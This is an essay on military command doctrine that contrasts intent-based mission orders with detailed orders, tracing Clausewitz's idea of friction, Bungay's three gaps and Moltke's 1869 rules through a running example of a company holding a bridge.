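# Friction and the three gaps: why orders state intent instead of detail

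## What is an intent-based order, and how does it differ from a detailed one?

An intent-based order gives a task, the reason for it and a few limits, and leaves the method to whoever carries it out. Armies call it a mission order. A detailed order also prescribes the method: the route, sequence, positions and timing. Soldiers have argued over which to use since at least the nineteenth century. The usual case for stating intent starts with friction. Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian officer who wrote *On War*, used that word for everything that makes real war differ from war on paper. Stephen Bungay, a British writer on strategy and management, later divided friction into three gaps: planners know less than they would like (the knowledge gap), people do something other than what the planners wanted (the alignment gap), and actions have effects nobody expected (the effects gap). He used the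 gaps to argue that orders should state a purpose and leave the method open.

The vocabulary is mostly military. The U.S. Army's *Mission Command* (ADP 6-0, 2019) defines an order as any spoken, written or signalled communication that conveys instructions from superiors to subordinates. The plan behind an order consists of the steps the planners have in mind and their assumptions about the enemy, the ground and the time available. The issuer gives the order, and the executor, human or machine, carries it out. The task is the thing to do, such as holding a bridge, and the purpose is the reason for doing it, perhaps that other troops need to cross. The end state is the set of conditions the issuer wants to exist when the work is over. A boundary is a limit the executor may not cross without permission, even if the purpose seems to call for it.

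### What current doctrine says

The U.S. Army defines mission orders as directives that stress "the results to be attained, not how they are to achieve them". It considers them a technique for writing orders, not a separate type of document. A mission order has the same five paragraphs as any other army order (situation, mission, execution, sustainment, command and signal) but differs in content. It gives the mission, the commander's intent, the general concept, each unit's tasks and the minimum of coordinating instructions. Each task states who, what, when, where and why, with emphasis on the why. The order leaves out how to carry out the tasks and anything the unit's standing procedures already cover.

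Commander's intent is a short statement of an operation's purpose and the end state wanted, written so that subordinates can keep working towards that result without further orders when the plan breaks down. It may also list key tasks that the force as a whole must do, such as controlling a certain hill. The U.S. Army wants the commander to write it personally, thinks that anything beyond a brief paragraph is probably too long, and expects soldiers two levels down to remember it. The statement should also explain how the operation serves the headquarters above. If a company commander ordered to hold a bridge knows what his superior's superior hopes to do with it, he can judge what to do when holding it becomes impossible.

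The 2019 edition replaced two 2012 manuals and still seems to be in force. USAREUR-AF's *Army Doctrine Publications (ADP) Crosswalk Table* (2026), a draft list from the U.S. Army's command for Europe and Africa, dates ADP 6-0 to 31 July 2019 but gives newer dates for several neighbouring manuals. The list is labelled "unofficial", so it is modest evidence. There is a newer doctrine note on command, but DVIDS's *ADN 1-26 Evolving the Command Post to Employ C2 Nodes* (2026), a video from the U.S. military's media service, presents it as guidance on splitting one large command post into smaller, dispersed ones, not on the definition of a mission order.

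A glossary on The Forge, an Australian defence website, gives the clearest definition of a detailed order, under the German name *Befehlstaktik* (command tactics). The issuer fixes the means, places, routes and times. If the situation changes so much that the executor cannot carry out the order, he reports this and waits for a new one. The glossary borrows this wording from Wikipedia, and it describes an extreme. Issuers of detailed orders often include alternatives for problems they foresee, and in practice orders fall somewhere between the purely detailed and the purely intent-based. The U.S. Army expects the level of detail to vary even within a single operation. In an air assault, it wants precise timing for the flight and landing, but much less detail for the ground fighting that follows.

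### One task, written twice

Suppose that a company of infantry must hold a bridge so that the reserve, a larger force waiting behind the front, can cross at noon. The company starts west of the river. A battalion commander who prefers detailed orders might write this:

> Leave the assembly area at 07:00. Take the valley road. Reach the bridge by 09:00. 1st Platoon digs in on the east bank to the left of the road, 2nd Platoon to the right of it; 3rd Platoon and the mortars stay on the west bank. Be in position by 10:00. Hold these positions until 14:00.

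The same commander, writing an intent-based order, might put it like this:

> The reserve crosses the river at noon to attack the town beyond it. Hold the bridge so the reserve can cross. At noon I want the bridge fit for heavy vehicles and no enemy close enough to fire on it directly. You have three platoons, the mortars and six trucks. Stay south of the railway, because our guns are firing north of it all morning. Ask me before damaging the bridge, even to keep the enemy from taking it.

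At 07:40 the company finds a landslide across the valley road. From the detailed order, the captain can work out little more than that he has left the plan. He could dig through and keep to the route, or go round and miss the 09:00 arrival, but he can't tell whether the route or the time matters more, because the order gives no reason for either and doesn't mention noon. If his radio works, he calls, the battalion commander picks another road, and the company loses only ten minutes. If it doesn't, he has to guess what his superior wanted or wait at the landslide until somebody finds him.

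The intent-based order gives the captain something to reason from. A track over the ridge to the south would bring the company to the bridge at about 10:30, which is late by the detailed timetable but leaves ninety minutes before the reserve arrives. A lane to the north is quicker, but it runs beyond the railway, and the boundary rules it out. The captain cannot see that his own side's guns are about to shell that lane, but the issuer can. Leaving the method open only works if the issuer passes on the few facts that would make an attractive method fatal.

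Knowing the purpose matters even more if the bridge turns out to be destroyed. A company with the detailed order could dig in around the rubble by 10:00, hold until 14:00 and still comply. A company that knows about the reserve would see that guarding rubble helps nobody, and would look for a ford and warn the battalion. Under U.S. Army doctrine, the captain should try to reach his commander before holding the ford on his own authority, if time permits, so that others can adjust. If he cannot reach anyone, or the chance is about to vanish, he should act, provided that the action serves the intent and its benefit outweighs the risk of disrupting the coordination of the wider operation. The manual treats this as a duty, which it calls disciplined initiative, and a subordinate who sticks to a plan that no longer works has failed in that duty.

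Other armies use nearly the same words but give subordinates less freedom. The essay on The Forge that accompanies the glossary argues that Australia adopted the German idea in the 1990s without the legal freedom that goes with it. On its account, a German subordinate may ask for different resources or timings and set guidance aside when it no longer fits the situation, while an Australian must still follow lawful orders. If that is right, an Australian captain at the landslide could have a well-written mission order and still hesitate to depart from any specific line in it.

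The intent-based order also has a disadvantage, as the same landslide shows. Under the detailed order, the battalion commander knows roughly where the company is at any time of the morning. Once the captain has turned onto the ridge track, the commander doesn't know unless the captain can tell him. Another unit may already be using that track, and the ambulances are on the valley road. A planner who fixes everyone's routes can keep columns from colliding, but a captain choosing on the spot can see only his own column.

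### Vague orders and absent commanders

An intent-based order leaves the method open but is exact about the result. "Secure the river area as you see fit" isn't an intent-based order, because the captain could not tell from it whether he had succeeded. The intent-based bridge order is longer than the detailed one and more exact about what matters, the state of the bridge at noon. The U.S. Army warns against orders so detailed that they stifle initiative and orders so general that they give too little direction. The Army's historical model for intent-based orders is Ulysses Grant's letter to William Sherman of April 1864, during the American Civil War. Grant named the enemy army that Sherman was to break up, told him to get as far into enemy country as he could and damage its war resources, and left him free to do it in his own way. He also asked for Sherman's plan as early as possible. Sherman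 sent it within the week and repeated the aim in his own words, a check that armies now call a backbrief.

Vagueness is dangerous partly because a broad enough purpose can cover almost any action. *Auftragstaktik (Mission Command)*, an article from the Australian Army's research centre on the German original of the idea, reports that by the Second World War senior German officers quite often pursued their own preferences and claimed to be following orders "to destroy the enemy". An intent that broad allows any course of action that involves fighting. According to the article, the German concept never meant freedom in this sense, and its founders expected obedience to the intent at all costs. German conservatives had foreseen the problem. In the late nineteenth century, the so-called normal-tacticians wanted binding, uniform procedures for the attack because they did not believe an army could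 concentrate its mass and firepower if each subordinate chose his own method. The German field manual of 1888 went against them, but the dispute continued into the twentieth century.

An issuer who leaves the method open still has control, though people often assume otherwise. American doctrine encouraged this mistake. In 2012 the army replaced the phrase "command and control" with "mission command" and used the new term for several things at once, which it acknowledged in its 2019 manual had created ambiguity. General Stephen Townsend, who then headed the army's training and doctrine command, conceded in remarks published by Joint Base Langley-Eustis that many soldiers found the idea "confusing or insincere". The 2019 revision restored the old phrase, and mission command is now one approach to command and control instead of a substitute for it, according to the U.S. Army's *Combined Arms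 Center launches new mission command doctrine*.

In the manual, commanders still exercise control under a mission order. The U.S. Army holds that they may delegate authority but never responsibility, so they must check on subordinates and redirect them when necessary. As far as possible, subordinates report what they intend to do and then do it unless the commander forbids it. A subordinate who hears nothing back therefore goes ahead, whereas under a detailed order he would wait. The captain on the ridge track, for example, sends a message about his new route, which gives the battalion commander the chance to stop him if another column is coming the other way.

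In the foreword to Finney and Klug's *Mission Command in the 21st Century* (2016), an anthology from the army's own press, Lieutenant General Robert Brown explains intent using two boxes, an image he borrows from a retired general, Jim Dubik. The large box represents the purpose, the end state and the limitations, which include both what headquarters demands and what it forbids. The smaller box inside it is the commander's intent. The commander's preferred solution sits in the middle of the smaller box, and a subordinate's may sit near a corner. The distance between them is risk, which the commander accepts. If a solution falls outside the smaller box, the commander must step in and steer the subordinate back. For example, the commander accepts a ridge track that he would not have chosen himself, but stops a captain who proposes to blow up the bridge.

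This is doctrine, a description of how orders should work, and the manual supports it mostly with stories. In one, high winds scattered American paratroopers over Sicily in July 1943. Small groups attacked whatever was near them, and German reports put their number at up to ten times the real figure. The manual takes this from a popular military website, and the story includes no comparison with troops under tighter orders. People are also unlikely to collect stories in which a subordinate understood the intent, improvised boldly and wrecked the operation. The bridge example shows why such failures must happen. The detailed order leaves a company stuck at a landslide or guarding rubble, but the intent-based order can send two columns up the same narrow track. To compare the two kinds of order, we need to know which failures each prevents and which it causes.

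## What did Clausewitz mean by friction?

Clausewitz borrowed "friction" from mechanics and compared an army to a machine that looks simple but runs badly. As remedies, he mostly recommended experience, drill and a commander with strong nerves, whereas defenders of intent-based orders use his idea to argue for giving subordinates freedom.

### The traveller, the battalion and the water

Clausewitz's best-known account of friction is a short chapter in the first book of *On War*, which he worked on for most of the last twelve years of his life and which his widow published after he died in 1831. "Everything is very simple in War, but the simplest thing is difficult", he writes, and he thinks nobody who has not seen war can quite imagine why.

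Clausewitz's first example of friction is an ordinary journey. Towards evening, a traveller expects to finish the last two stages with fresh horses on a good road. At the last station but one he finds no horses, or very bad ones. The country turns hilly, the roads are poor, the night is dark, and in the end he is glad to reach the next station and a miserable bed. Nobody opposed him, and he could have coped easily with any one of these setbacks. Olivia Garard, a former U.S. Marine officer, updates the story to air travel in *Reconsidering Clausewitz on Friction* (2023). The aircraft arrives late, the gate changes, a repair takes time, and then the crew reaches its limit on working hours and the airline cancels the flight. Clausewitz's traveller still reaches the next station, but Garard's passenger doesn't travel at all, because the small delays add up until they reach a fixed limit.

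Clausewitz argues that friction occurs throughout an army, not just at a few points that can be greased, as in a machine. A battalion consists of men who each have some friction of their own, and the least important of them can delay the rest or throw them into disorder. Danger and exhaustion make this much worse. He therefore rejects the idea that a commander's responsibility for his order and the battalion's discipline are enough to make it move as smoothly as a beam turning on an iron pin.

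Chance can therefore disrupt an operation at countless points, and Clausewitz takes the weather as his example. Fog hides the enemy, keeps a battery from firing at the right moment and stops a report from reaching the general. Rain turns a three-hour march into an eight-hour one and leaves the cavalry stuck in mud. The lost report matters because a general who never hears that his order has failed can't correct it.

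Clausewitz also compares acting in war to walking in water, where this most natural movement becomes difficult. In war, even actions that need no special skill become unreliable. He likens a good theorist to a swimming teacher who demonstrates strokes on dry land and looks ridiculous to anyone who has forgotten about the water. Theorists who have never been in the water only teach people how to walk, which they already know.

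Clausewitz says an iron will can overcome friction, but it crushes the machine along with the obstacles. If the captain from the bridge example drives his company over the ridge at a run, he may reach the bridge by the original 09:00 with men too tired to dig. Clausewitz expects this result to be common, but he still admires a strong will, which he compares to an obelisk where a town's main streets meet.

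### From a complaint in 1806 to a general concept

Clausewitz's idea of friction began as a complaint about colleagues. *Clausewitzian Friction and Future War* (Watts, 2004) traces its development over more than two decades, relying largely on the historian Peter Paret. Watts, a retired U.S. Air Force officer, asked whether new technology could remove friction from war and doubted that it could.

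Clausewitz's earliest known use of the word "friction" is in a letter of 29 September 1806 to Marie von Brühl, his future wife. Prussia was about to fight Napoleon with three commanders-in-chief and two chiefs of staff. The king was with the army, the Duke of Brunswick was the nominal commander, and Prince Hohenlohe had half the army. Gerhard von Scharnhorst, Clausewitz's teacher and one of the chiefs of staff, could not get them to agree to a bold campaign. Clausewitz complained that "constant friction with the opinions of others" was paralysing a gifted man. Less than three weeks later, the French destroyed the Prussian army at Jena and Auerstädt. Intent-based orders would have done little about this kind of friction, because commanders who disagree have no single intent to pass down.

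By his 1811 lectures at the Berlin war college on the use of small detachments, Clausewitz had identified two sources of friction. One was the many difficulties that stop an army from carrying out a precise plan accurately, which is close to his complaint in 1806. The other was chance, which he had not mentioned in the letter.

Chance mattered because some military writers of the time hoped to eliminate it. In 1804 Dietrich von Bülow claimed that success depended largely on the angle formed by lines drawn from the two ends of an army's base to its objective. If the angle was ninety degrees or more, he held, victory was as certain as anyone could reasonably expect. Clausewitz replied in 1805 that armies in Bülow's own historical examples had won from bases that failed this test and lost from bases that passed it. Scharnhorst had taught him that theory should help officers deal with surprises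 rather than promise them none. This is the background to the phrase "war on paper", since some of his contemporaries did believe that war could be worked out on paper.

In April 1812 Clausewitz finished an essay for the Prussian crown prince, whom he was tutoring. Shortly afterwards he left Prussian service to fight with the Russians against Napoleon. The essay, Clausewitz's *Principles of War* (1812), ends with eight main causes of friction, and he warns that a complete list may be impossible:

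1. The commander knows much less about the enemy's position and measures than his plan assumes.
2. Rumour, which for Clausewitz includes reports from spies and outposts, exaggerates the enemy's strength.
3. The commander is also unsure about the state of his own army, because he can rarely see all of it at once.
4. Subordinate commanders and troops run into difficulties and declare them insurmountable.
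5. Results are less exact than expected. Columns arrive hours late for no clear reason, and an outpost achieves less than it should.
6. The army is weaker than it looks from an armchair, where a sympathetic observer will overrate it by a third to a half.
7. The need to feed the troops pulls operations away from the best military course.
8. What the commander sees in battle is more vivid than what he worked out beforehand, and it inclines him to fear.

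Watts finds some overlap in the list, which also mixes different kinds of problem. Late columns and missing bread are problems with the army, while much of the rest concerns the commander's nerve. Clausewitz describes how uncertainty about the enemy makes a commander uneasy, then indecisive, and finally leads him to half measures. He seems more worried that a commander will abandon a sound plan too early than cling to a bad one. The modern argument for initiative starts from the opposite worry, that people will stick to a plan after it has stopped making sense.

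### One word for the whole and for a part

*On War* lists fewer causes of friction but uses a broader concept of it. In the chapter on military genius, Clausewitz names four elements that make up the atmosphere of war: danger, physical exertion, uncertainty and chance. Five chapters later, he lists them as danger, physical exertion, information and friction, and says their hindering effects together make up "a general friction". "Friction" therefore names both the whole and one of its parts. When he died, he considered only the book's first chapter finished, which may be why he never resolved this inconsistency.

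Friction in the narrow sense is the resistance inside one's own army that comes from all the people and equipment having to work together, as when a driver takes a wrong turning and blocks the column. General friction is the whole difference between real war and war on paper, so it also includes events such as the enemy arriving a day early. Clausewitz runs the two together in his chapter on friction, moving straight from the men in the battalion to the fog and the rain. Watts separates them and treats chance as a source of its own, which gives him five sources of general friction, and he then adds three more.

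The table below lists all eight of his items. The illustrative examples use the company that has to hold a bridge until the reserve has crossed.

| Source of general friction | Origin | At the bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Danger | Clausewitz's lists | Under shellfire, the captain overestimates the enemy |
| Physical exertion | Clausewitz's lists | Sentries fall asleep after a night march |
| Uncertain or imperfect information | Clausewitz's lists | The map shows a track that no longer exists |
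| Friction in the narrow sense | Clausewitz's lists | A truck breaks down and blocks the column |
| Chance | Clausewitz's lists | A landslide closes the valley road |
| Physical and political limits on the use of force | Later addition, from Book I | The government forbids shelling the town |
| Unpredictable interaction with the enemy | Later addition, from Book II | The enemy sees the company and attacks somewhere else |
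| Mismatch between ends and means | Later addition, from Book VIII | The reserve takes the town, and the enemy fights on regardless |

Clausewitz discusses the last three subjects in *On War* but does not include them in his lists of what makes up friction. Watts admits that his version goes well beyond most readings. He speculates that it comes closer to the view Clausewitz might have reached if he had lived to finish revising the book.

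Whether Watts's additions count as friction depends on what "war on paper" means. In his opening chapter, Clausewitz contrasts real war with a pure concept of war in which nothing logically limits the violence. Political limits do make real war different from that concept, so Watts is entitled to count them. In the chapter on friction, however, the paper is a general's plan, and a competent general already knows what his government has forbidden. This second meaning is more useful for a study of orders. The enemy's independent will clearly belongs on the list under either meaning, since no plan can fix what the enemy will do. The mismatch between ends and means is harder to place. Watts's example is the American war in Vietnam, where search-and-destroy operations and counting enemy dead were poor means of building a South Vietnamese state that could defend itself. Giving captains more freedom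 to choose their own search-and-destroy methods would not have solved that problem.

Garard regards friction as a condition of fighting, not a thing, and distinguishes it from the difference between plan and reality that it produces. She therefore thinks nobody can unleash friction on an enemy, though one can create situations that make it worse for him. The American fighter pilot and theorist John Boyd complained in the margins of his copy of *On War* that Clausewitz thought only about overcoming his own friction and never about magnifying the enemy's. Watts largely agrees with Boyd, although he finds a few hints in the book of using friction against the enemy. Garard imagines Clausewitz replying that a commander who is unsure of his own army can hardly be sure enough of the enemy's to manipulate it. Either way, the remedies Clausewitz proposed were for his own side.

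### What Clausewitz recommended

In the 1812 essay, Clausewitz tells the crown prince to simplify. Friction has ruined many good ideas, so a commander should choose a simpler and more modest plan even where a complicated one might have achieved more. He should prepare for misfortunes, examine reports critically, compare them and send for more. He should choose lieutenants he can rely on and then trust them. Above all he should be firm. If he listens to every subordinate who finds the march too long and the food impossible, he will end up doing nothing. He needs "a severity bordering on cruelty" to keep delays and shortfalls small, because only then can he know that everyone is doing everything possible. Clausewitz also recommends that he keep blind faith in his own earlier reflections despite the vivid impressions of battle.

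In *On War*, Clausewitz says a good general has to know friction so that he can overcome it where possible and doesn't expect more precision than it allows. He doesn't think the best general is the one most frightened by it. Officers learn about friction only through experience, which gives them a trained judgement that Clausewitz calls tact. An officer with tact sees at once that something won't work, much as a man of the world knows how to behave in company.

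Clausewitz thinks only an army's habituation to war can reduce friction. Experienced soldiers are like people whose eyes have adjusted to a dark room, while the novice sees nothing. No general can supply this habituation quickly, but peacetime exercises are a weak substitute if they include some of the causes of friction, so that leaders must use their judgement and resolution. Marching to exhaustion mainly prepares the mind, because a young soldier who has never been so tired tends to conclude that his commanders have made a mistake and lose heart. Clausewitz also advises an army that has been at peace for a long time to hire foreign officers who have recently fought, or to send some of its own to a war.

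Clausewitz says that only one oil reduces friction, but he offers another in a later chapter, where he discusses method. By method he means a standard way of doing something that suits most cases. He writes that constant drill gives troops a readiness and precision that "diminishes the natural friction". Garard treats habit and method as closely related, since both let people act when fear or confusion would otherwise stop them.

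### From friction to freedom for subordinates

Several of these passages look like early arguments for intent-based orders. Clausewitz wants exercises that train the judgement of individual leaders, which suggests he expected them to do more than obey. He tells the crown prince to trust his lieutenants. He says that tact matters more in a field full of small and varied things than in great decisions, where a commander can consult others. Those small and varied things are what a captain deals with. In his chapter on boldness, he considers an army fortunate if untimely boldness often appears in it, and claims, without offering a count, that over-anxiety causes a thousand times as many disasters as boldness does.

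Other passages in the same chapters point the other way. Clausewitz considers boldness a dangerous evil when it leads to disobedience, because nothing in war matters more than obedience. His passage on method fits the modern reading even less. Armies have more officers at lower ranks, and he concludes that less should depend on the judgement of each. The lowest officers know only the regulations and their own experience, so standard methods should support their judgement and guard against extravagant ideas. His lists of remedies for friction, in 1812 and in *On War*, don't include telling subordinates the purpose of an order.

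Later writers supplied that step. The German field manual that opposed binding attack procedures dates from 1888, more than half a century after Clausewitz's death. Watts lists the remedies in *On War* as combat experience, realistic manoeuvres and the genius of the leader. He then adds the German general staff's emphasis on individual initiative as an "institutional lubricant", and gives Scharnhorst much of the credit for it. Samuels's *Friction, Chaos and Order(s)* (2014) classifies command approaches by how a commander can respond to friction. It assesses how well each approach reduces friction on one's own side and then, following Boyd, how each can increase the enemy's. This kind of comparison is the right way to make the argument, but it is Samuels's own, built on Clausewitz's ideas.

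Friction gives strong grounds for expecting a detailed order to fail somewhere its issuer can't predict. It gives much weaker grounds for thinking that the executor should decide what to do next, though that later inference may still be a good one. Clausewitz's answer was usually that the commander should have foreseen trouble, kept the plan simple and held his nerve. But a simple plan can still dictate the method. "Everyone takes the valley road at dawn" is a simple order, and it leaves the captain at the landslide with no more to go on than the detailed one did.

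Justifying subordinates' freedom in carrying out orders takes three premises besides friction: the subordinate must see the relevant facts sooner or better than the commander, have the judgement to use them, and want what the commander wants, even when tired and frightened. Clausewitz's text partly supports the first, since fog can keep a report from reaching the general while the man on the spot sees what is in front of him.

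The modern case has improved most in its premise about judgement. Clausewitz limited the discretion of junior officers because he thought that many of them had only regulations and experience to draw on, and that reason is weaker in an army that educates its captains. He also said that the place for method depends on the nature of the activity and not strictly on rank. A captain who holds a bridge alone, out of radio contact, faces the kind of varied problem that Clausewitz left to the judgement of more senior men. Clausewitz also saw the danger of standard methods spreading too far up the ranks. In 1806, several Prussian generals attacked one after another in the oblique order, Frederick the Great's old formation, and ruined Hohenlohe's army. Clausewitz called this the most downright stupidity to which method had ever led.

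Clausewitz was most doubtful that commanders and subordinates want the same thing. One of his eight causes of friction is subordinates who declare every difficulty insurmountable, and an order that leaves the method open gives them more room to do so. The captain who is free to choose the ridge track can also decide that it is too steep for tired men, even though his order still requires him to hold the bridge at noon.

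## How does friction divide into three gaps, and what remedy goes with each?

In *The Art of Action* (2011), Stephen Bungay draws a triangle with plans, actions and outcomes at its corners. Things can go wrong between any two corners. He calls the gap between plans and outcomes the knowledge gap, the one between plans and actions the alignment gap, and the one between actions and outcomes the effects gap.

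In an interview with the business magazine Acumen, Bungay traces the gaps to people's limited knowledge and independent wills. Planners lack some facts they could have obtained and others, about the future, that nobody could. What they do know gets distorted as they pass it on, because listeners misunderstand it, draw different conclusions from it or have other interests. Customers and competitors then react as they please, and Bungay considers it normal for things to go wrong.

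The table sets out the framework. The wording of the remedies follows Bungay's *Strategy as Intent*, an article of 2011.

| Gap | Definition | Usual reaction | Bungay's remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | The difference between what planners would like to know and what they know | Ask for more detailed information | Plan only as far as you can foresee, and state an intent |
| Alignment | The difference between what the issuer wants done and what executors do | Give more detailed instructions | Tell people what to achieve and why, then ask what they will do |
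| Effects | The difference between what an action was expected to achieve and what it achieves | Impose more detailed controls | Let people adapt their actions within boundaries |

The three gaps overlap, so one failure can belong to more than one of them. If a company does exactly what the plan asked, and this has exactly the effect the planners expected, the outcome must match the plan. Any mismatch between plans and outcomes, which is where the knowledge gap lies, must therefore also show up in an action or its effect. The alignment and effects gaps are differences between what people wanted and what happened, but the knowledge gap is a difference between two amounts of knowledge, so it is easier to understand as a cause of the other two. Samuels narrows the knowledge gap to the local situation and asks whether the commander or the subordinate knows more about it, which is one of three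 questions behind his eight approaches to command.

### Sorting the failures at the bridge

The company that has to hold a bridge until the reserve has crossed can fail in at least three ways.

Suppose a landslide has blocked the valley road. This is a knowledge gap, because the battalion commander chose the route in the false belief that the company could use it. A scout sent out at dawn would have found a landslide that came down overnight, but not one that came down at 07:30, half an hour after the company set off. Bungay counts both as limits on knowledge, though more scouting can reduce only the first kind.

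Now suppose the company reaches the bridge and all three platoons dig in on the near bank. The enemy can then come up to the far end and fire on the reserve as it crosses. This is an alignment gap, because the battalion commander wanted troops on the far side. The captain may have misread the order, or understood it and thought the far bank too dangerous. The commander may even have written "west" when he meant "east". The gap would then be just as wide even though the captain did exactly what the order said, because the definition compares what people do with what the issuer wants, not with what he wrote.

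Finally, suppose the company holds the right bank and the enemy crosses upstream and attacks the reserve from the side. This is an effects gap, because the captain did what his commander wanted and the enemy went elsewhere in response. A useful test for telling it from a knowledge gap is whether a perfect picture of the situation at 07:00 would have revealed the problem. It would have shown an overnight landslide, but not a decision the enemy had yet to make. If the enemy had intended all along to use a ford that was missing from the commander's map, the same defeat would come from a knowledge gap.

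Right after a failure, people often lack the details they need to tell which gap it belongs to. A battalion commander who hears only that the enemy is across the river cannot tell whether his map was wrong, the captain disobeyed or the enemy was clever. He may well choose a remedy before he knows which.

### Why the usual reactions can backfire

Bungay thinks all three reactions make intuitive sense but make the problem worse in unpredictable environments. In a passage from his book quoted in the notes to a podcast, *Traction Heroes Ep. 29* (2026), he accepts that people in a stable environment can gather information, plan, supervise and measure with some reliability. He also gives credit to Frederick Winslow Taylor, the American engineer who wrote *The Principles of Scientific Management* (1911). Taylor studied repetitive jobs such as loading pig iron onto railway wagons and greatly improved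 their efficiency. He assumed that planners can know all they need, that planning and doing should be separate, and that there is one right way to do a job. Bungay objects that managers applied these assumptions to work that depends on local circumstances.

In a passage quoted in Cranfield University's *Book Review*, he writes that people dislike uncertainty and try to eliminate it, so "each gap provokes a common response", which is more detail of some kind.

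If the battalion commander waits for another patrol before he issues his order, he narrows the knowledge gap but may widen the alignment gap, because the captain has less time to study the order and explain it to his platoon leaders. Detail can also be worthless. O'Reilly's *Strategic Gaps*, a chapter from a book on product management, describes a technology chief who wanted every detail of a product that nobody had yet validated, to feel more certain. Much of what his staff could have told him would have been guesswork.

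Instructions go out of date because each detail in an order rests on an assumption. *The Art of Command*, a German text of 1907 that Tactical Notebook has partly published in English, illustrates this with an exercise. A regiment is attacking with two battalions in front and a third behind, and its commander sees a threat on the left. He should order, "The Third Battalion will cover the regiment's left flank." If he adds that the battalion should occupy Cherry Hill, the order may suit the moment and even match what the battalion commander would have chosen. But once the regiment moves forward, troops on Cherry Hill no longer protect its flank, and the commander has to send a new order. The shorter order relies on a competent battalion commander who will find the next hill himself. With a poor one, naming the hill at least protects the regiment for a while.

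Controls can distort what people do. In Bungay's *How to Make the Most of Your Company's Strategy* (2011), a manager called Joe runs a development centre, and part of his bonus depends on how many new products it delivers. He could easily raise the number by finishing the simplest projects, even though others would help the company more. His superiors presumably chose the target to make sure his work had an effect, but it gives him a reason to do something other than what they want. Parton, reviewing *The Art of Action* for the Royal Air Force's *Air Power Review*, also warns that people come to care about the items on a scorecard instead of the end they stand for.

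Close control also overloads the leader who exercises it. Bungay quotes the Prussian field marshal Helmuth von Moltke, who said that leaders who take charge of things at lower levels do other people's work and multiply their own tasks until they can't complete them all. Moltke thought it far more important for the person at the top to keep a clear picture of the whole than for any particular thing to be done a certain way. A battalion commander who spends the morning placing one company's machine guns is not following the other companies, so his knowledge gap grows.

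These mechanisms are believable, and most people who have worked in a large organisation will recognise them, but they show only that the usual reactions can do harm. A patrol that takes twenty minutes and finds the landslide is well worth the delay, and Bungay has no measure of how often the usual reactions do more harm than good.

### Moltke's rules of 1869

Bungay takes his remedies from Moltke, who became chief of the Prussian General Staff in 1857 and directed the victories over Austria in 1866 and France in 1870–71. Moltke attended the Berlin war school while Clausewitz was its administrator, and the two probably took no notice of each other. But in his selection *Moltke on the Art of War*, the historian Daniel Hughes presents Moltke as the main link between Clausewitz's theory and the Prussian army's practice, and says he went further than Clausewitz in wanting local commanders to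 act independently. Under new guidelines issued in 1858 for the General Staff's training exercises, commanders were to order as little as possible, and only what was practicable.

Part of the reason was the size and speed of modern war. Rosseels (2012), in *Moltke's Mission Command Philosophy in the Twenty-First Century*, credits Moltke as the first to see that one commander could no longer direct an army's formations from a central point.

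The war of 1866 showed Moltke what happens when subordinates act independently without enough guidance. In a self-critical memorandum for the king, he complained about both a lack of direction from above and the independent actions of lower commanders, some of whom had got into difficulties and lost men unnecessarily. Yet he defended two Austrian generals who had helped him win the battle of Königgrätz by pressing forward and exposing their flanks. He thought they could have reversed the result if they had attacked earlier or if the rest of their army had supported them. According to Bungay, Moltke decided against curbing initiative and instead wanted every level to understand enough of the higher command's intentions to be guided by them when it acted alone.

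Moltke turned this into rules in his *Instructions for Large Unit Commanders* of 1869. In the translation in *How the Germans Defined Auftragstaktik* (Vandergriff, 2018), he writes that "one does well to order no more than is absolutely necessary" and should avoid planning beyond the situation one can foresee. Bungay's remedy for the knowledge gap is almost the same. Moltke also thought it vital that subordinates understand an order's purpose, so that they can keep pursuing it when circumstances force them to depart from the order. Bungay applies this to the alignment gap. The remedy for the effects gap comes from Moltke's remark that each level should keep "freedom of action and decision within his authority".

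As Bungay translates him, Moltke also said that an order should tell subordinates everything they can't work out for themselves, and nothing else. The intent-based order for the bridge follows this rule, since it mentions the guns firing north of the railway but leaves out the route.

Bungay sorted Moltke's advice by gap, which makes it easier to teach but loses some of it. Moltke wrote that the higher the command, the shorter and more general its orders, and that each lower level adds whatever precision seems necessary. A soldier at the bridge might therefore receive a very detailed order about where to dig and which way to face from his sergeant, who is close enough to see the ground. Bungay's slogan, that detail is the enemy of clarity, is more sweeping than anything in Moltke's passage.

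The rules outlasted Moltke. The German infantry regulations quoted in the 1907 text told higher commanders, in Tactical Notebook's translation, not to give more orders than necessary or intervene in details.

Vandergriff, a retired U.S. Army major who writes on military education, would object to using the rules as a set of techniques. He sees *Auftragstaktik*, the German name for this approach to command, as a professional culture rather than a way to write short orders. In his view, that culture rests on strict selection and long training, officers learn to enjoy responsibility, and superiors rarely reproach anyone for showing initiative. If he is right, a manager cannot quickly fix an alignment gap with a statement of purpose. Bungay partly agrees, since he says his three principles depend on one another.

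### What the remedies do to the gaps

Only one of the remedies really closes its gap. If the captain knows the purpose and tells his commander what he plans to do, the difference between what the commander wants and what the captain does should shrink. Bungay nevertheless promises in his book's subtitle to show how leaders close the gaps, and reviewers have adopted the phrase. *Closing Implementation Gaps*, David Hurst's review in strategy+business, describes how each gap closes in turn.

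Stating an intent makes the battalion commander's plan depend less on what he doesn't know, though he learns nothing new about the valley road. If he hasn't fixed the route, he loses little when it turns out to be blocked. Similarly, letting the captain adapt may shorten the time the company spends doing something that has stopped working, even though the enemy is no easier to predict. Bungay's wording supports this modest reading, since he tells leaders not to attempt perfect plans or try to predict effects, "because you can't".

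He considers clear intent the hardest of the remedies because it forces leaders to choose, and he suggests a test for it. A company wants sales to grow by 5 per cent at a margin of 15 per cent, and a salesman could win a large order that would bring growth of 6 per cent at a margin of 12 per cent. If he has only the two targets and can't tell from them whether to take the order, the company hasn't given him a clear intent, and his superiors have passed the difficult choice down to him.

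For the effects gap, the hard part is setting the boundaries. Bungay wants them broad enough for people to make real decisions but narrow enough that a mistake won't lead to disaster. This advice is sensible but somewhat circular, because a leader who knows which mistakes would be disastrous can already predict a good deal about effects.

Bungay's most ambitious claim is that alignment and autonomy don't have to compete. On his account, Moltke saw that people can agree closely about what to achieve and why while choosing for themselves how to do it, and that "the more alignment you have, the more autonomy you can grant". Most people would have concluded that the Prussian officers who had charged off in different directions had too much freedom. Bungay's claim seems right at the bridge, as long as the captain's choice of method affects only his own company. When it affects another company,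 agreement about the purpose isn't enough.

### Which sources of friction fall outside the gaps

Watts's list of eight sources of general friction is a good check on whether the three gaps cover everything. The table below is not Bungay's, and some of its entries are debatable.

| Source of friction | Gap | Does Bungay's remedy help? |
|---|---|---|
| Danger | Can widen any of them | No, it leaves the fear as it was |
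| Physical exertion | Can widen any of them | No, it leaves people just as tired |
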